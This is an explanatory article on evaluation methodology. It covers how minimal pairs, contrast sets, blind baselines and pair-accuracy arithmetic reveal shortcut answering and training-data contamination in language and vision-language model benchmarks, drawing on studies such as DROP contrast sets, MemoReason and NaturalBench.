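# Minimal pairs for detecting shortcut answering in language model evaluations

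## What a pair of near-identical questions can show

In language model testing, a minimal pair is a test item and a copy edited as little as possible so that a different answer becomes correct. Researchers use these pairs to check whether a model's right answers depend on the text, picture or problem it received. They need these pairs because a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with an answer key) usually yields a single score, which counts an answer as right however the model reached it.

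Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, give a simple example for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The question is "What is the speed limit on this road?", the options are 25, 35 and 45, and the sign in the photograph shows 35. They used an image generator to make a second picture with the same overall composition but a sign showing 45, and kept the question and options the same. A model that reads the sign will answer 35 for the first picture and 45 for the second. One that answers 35 both times also gets the published question right, so the benchmark score would not distinguish between them.

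The published question is called the original item, and the altered version is called its twin. An item together with one or more twins is also called a contrast set.

Linguists use "minimal pair" for a different kind of test. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, traces its use on language models to Marvin and Linzen in 2018, who paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differed in a single feature, such as subject-verb agreement ("the cats sleep", "the cats sleeps"). The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it a question, and the model passes if the acceptable sentence is more probable. BLiMP, a well-known collection, contains 67,000 pairs of this kind. Random guessing would pass half of them, since each pair is a single choice between two sentences.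 The road-sign pair consists of two well-formed questions, each with a correct answer. The model sees them separately and has to get both right.

### How a model can be right without the input

The model that answers 35 twice has taken a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Shortcuts work when the model has a good prior, which is its expectation about the answer before it uses the input.

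One kind of prior comes from knowledge of the world. If most roads that look like the one in the photograph have a limit of 35, then 35 is a sensible answer even with the sign covered up. A plausible guess can also answer a text-only question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in which Sammy wants to go where the people are. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The association between "people" and "populated areas" can be enough to pick the right one.

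Wording habits are harder to see because they come from the people who wrote the test. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For one large dataset, SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were common in contradicting hypotheses. Presumably, workers who needed a false statement about people in a photo often wrote that they were sleeping. A model can learn that "sleeping" signals a contradiction and ignore the premise.

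Answer options can also reveal the correct answer. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks by trying to answer the items from the options alone, with neither the question nor the video. Accuracy was above chance by a statistically significant margin on 78 benchmarks, and by 63 percentage points on the worst one. In an extreme case from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task with a fixed layout, where guessing would yield 20%.

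The remaining source is contamination, which here means the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may remember that the answer to this question is 35. Nwadike and colleagues separate this from a milder condition in which the model has trained on many problems of the same type but not on the test items. In their example from school mathematics, a solver who has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one who has seen 10,000 may complete the next by habit.

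Contamination is hard to establish from outside because the training data of most leading models is secret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a question on the web does not prove that a model has memorised it.

### What a blind baseline reveals

The oldest check for shortcuts is to remove the part of the input that the model should need and measure how accurately it still answers. This accuracy is called a blind baseline. Examples are accuracy on the road-sign item without the photograph and accuracy on natural language inference without the premise.

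Models can score high on visual benchmarks without seeing the images or videos. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks with the visual material removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with it. That ratio somewhat overstates how well they did, because it includes correct guesses, and guessing alone scores 50% on a yes-or-no test. Song and colleagues subtract chance and still find the problem. On 35 of their 115 benchmarks, at least one method that never saw a frame came within five percentage points of the accuracy of a strong model with the video, though on a few of those the strong model itself scored close to chance.

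The figure also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they asked the question as if the image were there. A blind baseline that asks the model to guess can therefore understate how much of a test the model could answer without the image.

A high blind score doesn't show where the shortcut comes from. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found accuracy well above chance without any video on six benchmarks. They don't attribute this to memorisation, since plausible answers, flaws in the items and contamination would all produce it. *Mirage* reports another experiment that shows this caution is justified. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark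 of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The model was released a year before ReXVQA, so leaked test items are a very unlikely explanation. Regularities in how the questions were written were enough for the model to reach that score.

A more basic limit is that a blind baseline describes a model that lacks the input, while the score people care about comes from a model that has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this argument in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare the model to a student whose practice questions allow cheating. Without the reading passage, the student has to cheat to answer at all, but the same student may well have learned to read the passage when it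 is provided.

Elazar and colleagues explain why no version of the blind baseline can show how a model normally answers. If the researcher trains a separate model on hypotheses alone, the result concerns a different model. If the researcher instead gives the ordinary model half an input, that input is unlike anything in its training, and the answer may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the model's normal habits. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an ordinary answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model ignored an image it received, so comparing answers with and without the image gives only a proxy.

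Srikanth and Rudinger kept the premise in the input and edited it. They trained RoBERTa, a language model of modest size, on SNLI. It reached 70% accuracy with hypotheses alone and 91% with premises as well. They then chose items that a model could get right from the hypothesis alone, or from simple word statistics, and rewrote the premises by hand so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted it because the girl was walking an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would have given the same answer as before and got the edited item wrong.

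For five of the six possible changes of label, the full model got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right. For the change from "neutral" to "entailment", it got only 42% right. On a second set of 300 edited items, from a related task, it scored about 75%. The model therefore mostly used the premise, although it could have ignored it. This is good evidence about one model and two datasets, but it does not generalise as far as the paper's title suggests. Elazar and colleagues ran a test that takes less work on ten datasets, replacing the premise or picture with a random one and checking whether the answer changed. They found that reliance on shortcuts varied with the dataset. They also found that as GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it became less sensitive to the swapped part, which should worry anyone who looks only at accuracy.

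### The arithmetic of pairs

When each item has a twin, a researcher can report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. Some papers call it consistency or question accuracy. It behaves quite differently from ordinary accuracy, most clearly when there are two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and each is correct for one member of the pair.

A model that ignores the difference between the two questions gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right in every pair. Its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. A model that guesses at random on each question independently also gets 50% accuracy, but it gets both questions right in a quarter of pairs. *Vinoground* (2024), a test built from pairs of short videos, therefore sets its chance level for two-question pairs at 25%. The chance level drops when there are more options. With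 the three speeds on the road sign, independent guessing solves one pair in nine.

Let *p* be pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right. Let *u* be the share with exactly one right and *w* the share with none. These add up to 1, and average accuracy over all the questions is *a* = *p* + *u*/2. Pair accuracy therefore cannot exceed *a*, and it equals *a* only when *u* = 0, meaning the model gets each pair entirely right or entirely wrong. For a given *a* of at least one half, pair accuracy is lowest when *w* = 0. Then *u* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 2*a* − 1. If *a* is below one half, the lowest possible pair accuracy is zero.

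Suppose a model solves 60% of the pairs and gives one fixed answer to both members of each remaining pair. It earns 60 points from the pairs it solves and half of the other 40, so its accuracy is 80% and its pair accuracy 60%, exactly the floor. Other models could reach the same 80% differently:

| Behaviour on two-choice pairs with swapped answers | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both members, always | 50% | 0% |
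| Independent guess on every question | 50% | 25% |
| Solves 60% of pairs, same answer twice on the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Solves 60% of pairs, guesses independently on the rest | 80% | 70% |
| Solves 80% of pairs, gets both members wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the result in the first row in *Beyond Correct Answers*. They used 48 pairs of photographs, and each pair came with a claim about left and right that was true of one photograph and false of the other. When they replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, five of their six models scored exactly 50% and solved no pairs. (The sixth often failed to answer in the required format.) The five models had to score this way because the two requests in each pair had become identical, and a model that always picks its most likely answer gives identical requests the same answer. *NaturalBench* (2024)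 also asks one question about two images with opposite answers, so that models that ignore the images can't beat chance.

The results with the real photographs are more informative. GPT-4o answered 65.6% of the questions correctly and got both questions right in 35.4% of the pairs. By the formula above, the share of pairs with exactly one right answer is twice the difference between these figures, or about 60%. On pairs like these, exactly one right answer means the model gave both pictures the same answer. LLaVA, an older open model, had 53.6% accuracy, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But its pair accuracy was 15.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it gave both pictures the same answer in about three-quarters of the pairs.

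Reporting one accuracy for the original items and another for the twins, without matching them up, loses information. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) proves that if the two accuracies are *A*₀ and *A*₁, pair accuracy can lie anywhere from max(0, *A*₀ + *A*₁ − 1) to min(*A*₀, *A*₁). Unlike twins, the paper's pairs have the same correct answer for both members. Each pair describes one queue of people in two ways, with some statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" changed to "Bob is behind Amy". The proof uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it applies to twins as well.

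Accuracy on pairs can be much lower than accuracy on single descriptions. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on one set of descriptions and 72.0% on the other, but got both descriptions right in 54.6% of pairs. The two similar scores look like a stable ability, but they are compatible with any pair accuracy from 42% to 70%. On queues of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original descriptions but on both descriptions in only 56.8% of pairs.

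The range of possible pair accuracies narrows when one score is near 100%. A model that gets every original item right and 60% of the twins must have a pair accuracy of 60%, and the drop between the two scores already shows the problem. Matching each original to its twin matters most when there is no drop. For example, the model in the worked example would score 80% on both the originals and the twins if it fixed on the original answer half the time and on the twin's answer the other half.

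### Twins and reworded forms

Jiang and Zhai's second descriptions are reworded forms, which are edited copies that keep the same correct answer. Rewording and twinning both alter a published item, and papers often group them together as "perturbations", but they test for different things. A model that always gives the same answer will score the same on a reworded form as on the original. A twin has a different correct answer from the original, so that model will get at least one of the two wrong and fail the pair.

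*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how memorising and reasoning models should respond to each kind of edit. A model that relies on memory should be largely unaffected by a small edit that changes the meaning, because it may still recall the old answer, and it may fail on a paraphrase because the familiar wording is gone. A model that works from the question should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. The table adds a third model, which follows a world-knowledge prior.

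| | Original item | Reworded form | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the input | Right | Right | Right |
| Model that has memorised the item | Right | Right if it still recognises the item, otherwise uncertain | Wrong if it still recognises the item, with the original answer |
| Model that follows a world-knowledge prior | Right, if the plausible answer is correct | Right | Wrong, with the original answer |

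Real models don't fit these types exactly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models which fail a question as published often succeed on a paraphrase of it, which memorisation cannot explain. Part of any drop in accuracy on reworded questions is therefore ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. With twins, the edit can make a question harder, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

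The specific wrong answer a model gives to a twin helps show why it failed. An original-answer error is a wrong answer to the twin that would be correct for the original item, such as "35" when the redrawn sign shows 45. If the redrawn sign were just hard to read, the model should answer 25 about as often as 35. If it answers 35 far more often, something is biasing the model toward the original answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) applies a similar idea to 320 questions about long videos, marking the specific wrong option that would seem plausible to a model that saw only the question or a short clip.

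The measure needs at least three possible answers. With two, every wrong answer to a twin is the original answer, so the count gives no information beyond the error rate. With *k* options, a model that errs at random gives the original answer in one out of *k* − 1 of its errors, or half of them for the three speeds. Only the excess over that rate counts as evidence, and even that may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Free-answer questions, such as those that ask for a number, are much better suited because a model is unlikely to give the original answer by chance.

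### Why a pair cannot tell memory from expectation

The last two rows of the table have the same answer in the twin column. A model that answers 35 for both pictures may have seen the photograph and its answer in training, or it may have judged from the houses and the width of the road that 35 is the likely limit. The pair shows that the model failed to use the sign, but not which explanation is correct. Counting original-answer errors does not help, since either cause produces them.

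Adding a reworded version of the question helps only if the model fails on it. The model may then have memorized the exact text of the original, though the new phrasing itself may also have caused the failure. If the model succeeds, it may still be relying on its prior, or on a memory of the original that survives paraphrasing.

A control pair can separate memory from expectation. It follows the same editing rules but starts from an item that was never public, such as a new photograph of a similar road with a 35 sign, so the model cannot have memorized it. If the model still gives the original answer after the edit as often on control pairs as on published pairs, expectation alone can account for its errors. If it does so more often on the published pairs, and the two sets match in difficulty and plausibility, the excess is evidence of contamination.

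## Contrast sets for ten language datasets, and passages with fictitious facts

Researchers were already writing test questions in near-identical pairs by 2011, when the Winograd schemas appeared, but they wrote both questions in each pair from scratch. In *Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) instead edited test items from ten existing benchmarks by hand. The benchmarks' subjects included reading comprehension, film reviews, grammar, the order of events in news reports, and sentences about photographs. In most cases the editors had built the benchmark themselves. The paper introduced the term "contrast set" and gave a simple picture of why a benchmark needs one.

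### Gaps in the test data

The picture is a flat plane with points of two colours. Each point is a test item, positioned by its features and coloured by its correct answer. The true border between the colours is winding, so a model needs a complicated curve to get every point right. But if the item writers' habits left parts of the plane empty, a much simpler line may separate all the remaining points.

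Gardner and colleagues call these empty parts systematic gaps. Researchers usually collect one pool of items and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then have the same gaps, so a model that has learned the simple line scores well on the test. Collecting more items in the same way doesn't help.

SNLI has a gap of this sort for the word "sleeping", which almost never occurs in a hypothesis that follows from its premise, in either the training or the test items.

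A model's decision boundary is where its answer switches from one label to another. Researchers can't fill every gap in a dataset, but they can pick one test item and add a few similar items on both sides of the true boundary, where the correct label changes. The new items test the local decision boundary, which is the part of the model's boundary near the original item. The original and new items together form a contrast set. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every item correctly. If each set contains only the original and one new item, contrast consistency is the same as pair accuracy.

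There is no agreed measure of distance between sentences, so the editors decide what counts as close. The edits "typically" change the correct answer, but not always. In MATRES, the benchmark on the order of events, one edit moved the clause about Colonel Collins's selection as an astronaut to the front of the sentence without changing the order of events. The result is a reworded form, so some of the published contrast sets contain reworded forms as well as twins.

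### Editing DROP and a grammar test

DROP is a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic. Its passages come from Wikipedia and describe American football games, census results and wars. Gardner and colleagues knew of several patterns that made its questions easier than they looked. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" questions was 2. When a question asked which of two events came first, the passage usually mentioned the earlier one first. Many questions needed only one step of reasoning.

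The editors used three strategies:

- They added reasoning steps, copying kinds of steps that were common in the training questions. A question about the difference between a quarterback's first and last touchdown passes became one about his first pass and another player's shortest.
- They reversed part of a question's meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", or asked which countries took part instead of how many.
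- They changed the order of events, either in the question, in the passage or through the dates.

In one passage about 1625, Spain regains Bahia in the spring, and a later sentence reads, "In the autumn they repulsed the English at Cadiz." The question is which happened first, and the answer is Bahia. The edited passage moves the victory at Cadiz to the winter of the year before but still mentions it second, so the right answer becomes Cadiz. A model that goes by the order of mention will answer Bahia both times.

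The researchers sorted 100 of the edits by strategy and scored MTMSN, a strong DROP model of the time, on each group. They used F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. MTMSN scored 79.9 on the original test set, 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on reversed questions and 47.3 on reordered events. Adding steps lowered the score least, which eases the worry that this strategy simply makes questions harder. Reordering events, which attacks a known shortcut most directly, lowered it most, though only 25 of the 100 edits were of that kind.

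The procedure was different for dependency parsing, in which a program links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". The editor searched collections of hand-analysed sentences for ambiguities like this one, replaced a noun phrase so that the other reading became correct, and marked the new links. Few sentences allowed a natural edit. The editor produced 150 pairs, half changing the link from a noun to a verb and half from a verb to a noun.

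The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals (97) and 46.0% of the edited sentences (69), but in both members of only 17.3% of pairs (26). It therefore got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs and neither in 10. The phrase usually had only two plausible places to attach, so one right answer generally means that the parser chose the same place twice. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it was "almost always" unable to change its attachment. By these counts, it failed to do so closer to three-quarters of the time, which is still a striking failure. A parser of the same design scored 95.7% on the standard English test, where few of the words pose this problem.

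### Scores of the models of 2020

For each benchmark, the researchers took a model that was at or near the best at the time, trained it on the original training set, and tested it on the original and edited items. The table gives seven of the ten results. The models date from 2019 and 2020, and most were built on BERT or similar language models that are tiny by current standards.

| Benchmark | Task | Edits per original | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
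|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| English parsing | Where does a phrase attach? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
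| MC-TACO | How long or how often do things happen? | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the measures differ and consistency becomes stricter as the number of edits per item grows. But within each row, the score fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points on the edited items.

The edited items might have been harder than the originals or badly made. To check, team members who had not written the items answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four benchmarks. Their accuracy was lower on the edited versions by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, which tests whether a reader can apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation. The model lost 15.2 points on ROPES. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can follow who "he" or "she" refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so some of the model's drop there may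 come from harder questions.

Low consistency can also be a by-product of low accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, proposed a correction for benchmarks with one twin per item. Take *n* pairs and a model with *a* right answers among the 2*n* questions. If those right answers fell at random, the probability of exactly *c* complete pairs would be

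P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) · C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) · 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first factor chooses the complete pairs. The second chooses the pairs with exactly one right answer, and the power of two covers which member is right in each of them. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* right answers. Adding up these probabilities for every value up to the model's actual number of complete pairs gives its relative consistency. A value near 100% means that an equally accurate model would rarely have done better by luck.

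The parser and the ROPES model had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser's relative consistency was close to zero, while the ROPES model's was 97.8%. This is because the parser gave more right answers overall, 55.3% against 40.1%. If right answers were distributed at random, the parser would have gotten both answers right in about 31% of its pairs, and the ROPES model in about 16%.

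The formula treats all questions as equally hard. But twins share a passage and a topic, so a model tends to get both right or both wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit, which raises relative consistency. A value near zero is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses a shortcut than a value near 100% is that it doesn't.

Later models did better on DROP but did not close the gap. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. It scored 84.3 on the originals, with a consistency of 53.5%. On CondaQA, a test about negation that puts each question to four versions of a passage, its accuracy was 72.4% and its consistency 45.9%. People scored 91.9% and 81.6%. Much stronger models have come out since. The DROP contrast set has been public since 2020, so a current model may have trained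 on both the originals and the edited versions.

### Who should write the edits

Gardner and colleagues wanted benchmark authors to write their own contrast sets, ideally before release. Authors know which ability the test is for and which changes would probe it, and the team found this hard to explain to crowd workers. They also thought the work was modest, at about a person-week for roughly 1,000 edited items. An edit took one to three minutes for most benchmarks, but longer for some. Three people made and checked the 947 DROP edits in about 16 hours. The film reviews took 70 hours for 588 items, because reversing a verdict means changing many sentences. Each parsing edit took 10 to 15 minutes.

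Another rule was to keep models out of the editing. Some benchmark builders show each draft question to a model and keep only those it gets wrong. The resulting items are hard for that model in particular, so the collection reflects the model's quirks more than the task. Gardner and colleagues did allow a look at a model's answers to a few early edits, to learn which kinds of change were worth the time.

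Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, a researcher looks for a change that flips the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, which reveals that the model reacts to something it should ignore. To make a contrast set, an editor changes test items so that their correct answers change, without consulting any model. If a model's answer to an edited item stays the same, the model has ignored a change it should have reacted to.

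The edits also had to be small and stay within what the benchmark already tested. A small edit keeps most of the original wording, including any words that gave away the answer, and in the edited version those words point to the wrong answer. An edit that introduced a new kind of difficulty would lower the score whether or not the model had been using the shortcut.

In 2020 the researchers thought the work was unlikely to be automated, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer must usually be able to do the task. Gill and colleagues tried it with GPT-4-Turbo, revising their instructions over several rounds and filtering the output. Many of the generated edits followed the guidelines well, and researchers often preferred them to human edits, but they were easier. On DROP questions with an added reasoning step, GPT-4o's consistency was 34% on the human-written questions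 and edits and 60% on the generated ones. The models' ranking also changed. Of five models tested on CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest consistency on the human version and the lowest on the generated one. A newer model might write harder edits, but the result shows that checking whether edits are valid is not enough.

Gardner and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that failure on a contrast set shows that the model's boundary is wrong near that item, but success doesn't show that it is right, because a handful of edits can't cover every nearby case. A model could pass the Cadiz pair by comparing dates correctly and still fail if the passage said "two years after the fall of Breda" instead of giving a date.

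### Edits used for training

Texts edited in this way can also serve as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data is the original training set plus these revised copies.

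A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, was right on 80.0% of original test reviews and 51.0% of revised ones, about the same as guessing. Among other things, it had learned that "romantic" signals a good review and "horror" a bad one. Workers had no reason to change such words when revising a review, so in the combined data "horror" appears in both a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same review and no longer helps predict which is which. After training on both versions, the classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Training on twice as many original reviews instead gave 54.3% on revisions, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

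Their SNLI results show especially clearly how a shortcut that works on ordinary items can fail on their twins. A model given only the hypotheses answered 69% of the ordinary test items correctly. On items with a revised premise and the same hypothesis, it scored 15.4%, less than half the score from always choosing the most common label.

This kind of training doesn't always help. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, traces one cause to workers who rely on a few simple patterns when editing. If a review's verdict depends on many features and the edits change only some of them, the model can learn to rely on the edited features and neglect the rest. Editing can also leave traces in the text that a model learns to recognise.

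### Replacing the facts in a passage

The 2020 contrast sets changed a few words and kept the subject of the passage, so a model reading about Spain in 1625 can still use what it has learned about Spanish history. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the subject itself to test how well a model reasons about a passage when it has no prior knowledge of anything in it.

They began with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, which nearly every model will have read in training. Each passage has 12 questions. Annotators marked the names, numbers and dates in the text and gave each a type, so that a company could only be replaced by another company. Then they wrote rules to keep the passage coherent. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still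 add up. Events must stay in order, and people must have realistic lifespans. The researchers then generated ten fictitious versions of each passage, checking that the invented names did not exist and using a solver to pick numbers that obeyed the rules.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people reviewed them. The reviewers corrected almost half of the questions and answers, and the whole job took around 200 hours. That is far longer than a contrast set takes to make, but the templates can produce new versions at any time.

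One fictitious passage describes the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the founding of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The model must work out how many years separate the two events, and the correct answer is 11. The passage is evidently a disguised account of France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded the Fifth Republic 14 years later, in 1958. A model that repeated the facts about France would output 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, output 9.

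Every name and number changes in these copies, so they are not minimal pairs in the usual sense, but the structure of the text and the steps that lead to the answer stay the same. *SynthWorlds* (2025) used a similar design, with parallel sets of documents about real and invented entities, but had language models write the documents from lists of facts. Tighidet and colleagues kept the original sentences, so differences in wording can't explain any gap. They make a related criticism of an earlier benchmark, CofCA, which used different questions for its factual and fictitious passages, so its gap could have come from the questions.

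A third of the questions have answers that change with the facts, a third have answers that stay the same, and the rest can't be answered from the passage, so the model should decline to answer them. On reasoning questions whose answers change, all nine models scored lower with the fictitious passages, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Over all the questions, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

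The drop could have come from models reciting the real answer, as in the France example. The researchers therefore measured what share of the wrong answers to fictitious questions were original-answer errors. They report rates between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions and conclude that models rarely recite the real answer.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers calculate the rate as an average over questions, counting a question with no errors as zero. The main results are consistent with the same method. On questions that only ask the reader to find a fact in the passage, Claude made 41 errors and has a rate of 1.0%, but a single recited answer would be 2.4% of those errors. Averaging in zeros lowers the rate most for the models that make the fewest errors. If the main results do use this method, Claude's published rate of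 2.0% on reasoning questions could mean that anywhere from about 2% to 19% of its 325 errors were recited answers. Recitation is still not the main cause of the drop, but it may not be negligible.

It is unclear what else causes the drop. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data can be inspected, the researchers found no clear relationship between how common a passage's names are and how much accuracy falls when they are replaced. Accuracy should fall most for very common names if exposure to names in training were the reason. The researchers also tried replacing only some of the entities. Claude's accuracy was lowest, at 91.88%, with 80% replaced, though the difference from full replacement is too small to mean much. Partly altered passages can contradict facts a model learned in training about the names that remain.

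### Counting flips in both directions

An average drop doesn't show how many individual answers changed, so Tighidet and colleagues matched each factual answer with the answers to its ten fictitious versions and calculated two rates. The forward flip rate is the share of fictitious versions the model got wrong, among those whose factual question it got right. The mirror flip rate is the share of fictitious versions whose factual question the model got wrong, among the versions it got right. The table gives both rates for five of the nine models, with 95% intervals in brackets and the last column in percentage points.

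| Model | Forward flips | Mirror flips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.51% [4.36, 6.75] | 2.07% [1.29, 2.96] | 3.45 [2.00, 4.91] |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.32% [5.03, 7.69] | 2.81% [1.96, 3.72] | 3.51 [1.96, 5.11] |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.75% [4.51, 7.07] | 4.28% [3.26, 5.35] | 1.47 [−0.16, 3.11] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.78% [7.23, 10.43] | 7.15% [5.68, 8.69] | 1.62 [−0.64, 3.90] |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 16.87% [15.13, 18.64] | 11.03% [9.49, 12.66] | 5.84 [3.62, 8.03] |

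The forward rate is misleading on its own. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each setting, with its errors falling at random. It will fail the fictitious versions of 10% of the factual questions it got right, even though familiar names gave it no advantage. The forward rate includes only questions the model got right in the factual setting, so it can record losses but not gains. The mirror rate has the same bias in the opposite direction, and for this model it would also be 10%.

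Llama-3.1-8B has a higher forward rate than Claude, but it flips almost as often the other way, and the interval for the difference between its two rates includes zero. Most of its flips therefore look like the ordinary unreliability of a weaker model rather than dependence on familiar facts. Claude flips less often, but its flips are much more lopsided. The interval for the difference lies above zero for seven of the nine models.

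The difference between the forward rate *F* and the mirror rate *M* is closely tied to the drop in accuracy, so it is not independent evidence that familiarity helps. Let *A*₀ be accuracy on the factual questions and *A*₁ accuracy on the fictitious ones. The share of pairs with both answers right equals both *A*₀(1 − *F*) and *A*₁(1 − *M*), so *F* is larger than *M* exactly when *A*₀ is larger than *A*₁. The two rates do add information about how many answers changed in each direction. When the facts became fictitious, Claude went from right to wrong on 5.3% of all pairs and from wrong to right on 1.9%, a net drop of 3.4 points.

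## Paired images and videos with one question and opposite answers

Image pairs keep the question and change the picture, much as text pairs can keep the question and change the passage. Researchers turned to them because VQA (2015), an early test with questions about photographs, was too easy to answer without looking at the photographs. According to *NaturalBench*, the right answer to VQA questions beginning "Do you see a..." was "yes" 87% of the time. People presumably asked mostly about things they could see in the photograph, so a model could learn to answer "yes" from the wording alone.

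The second version, VQA v2 (2017), paired questions with a second photograph for which the answer was different. Crowd workers started with a photograph, a question and its answer, then looked through up to 24 similar photographs for one that changed the answer. The search was slow, and the photograph they chose could differ from the original in many ways besides the one that changed the answer. Searching was the practical option in 2017, but an image generator can now redraw a single detail, as in the road-sign example.

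### Two images and two questions

*NaturalBench* added a second question to each pair of images. Suppose one photograph shows a woman standing behind a seated man, and another shows a man standing behind a seated woman. The answer to "Is the man seated?" is "yes" only for the first photograph, and the answer to "Is the woman seated?" is "yes" only for the second. A model that answers each question the same way for both photographs, such as one that always answers "yes", gets only two of the four combinations right.

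The researchers used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, to find pairs of captioned photographs that the models mixed up. ChatGPT then used each pair's captions to write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs. Two people answered each question for each photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third choice, and the team kept only the items on which the two people agreed. This yielded 7,600 items in English, or 1,900 groups of four.

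To check for shortcuts, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers from each of six older benchmarks, without the images, and tested it on the other half. The model could learn the question writers' habits, as in the chest X-ray experiment. It scored well above chance and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, a small vision-language model trained with the images. On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance after the same training.

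MMStar, one of the six benchmarks, already excluded questions that models could answer without seeing the image. But in its questions about emotions, "sad" was still three times as likely as "happy" to be the correct answer. Removing individual questions can leave such an imbalance, whereas pairing items with opposite answers cancels it.

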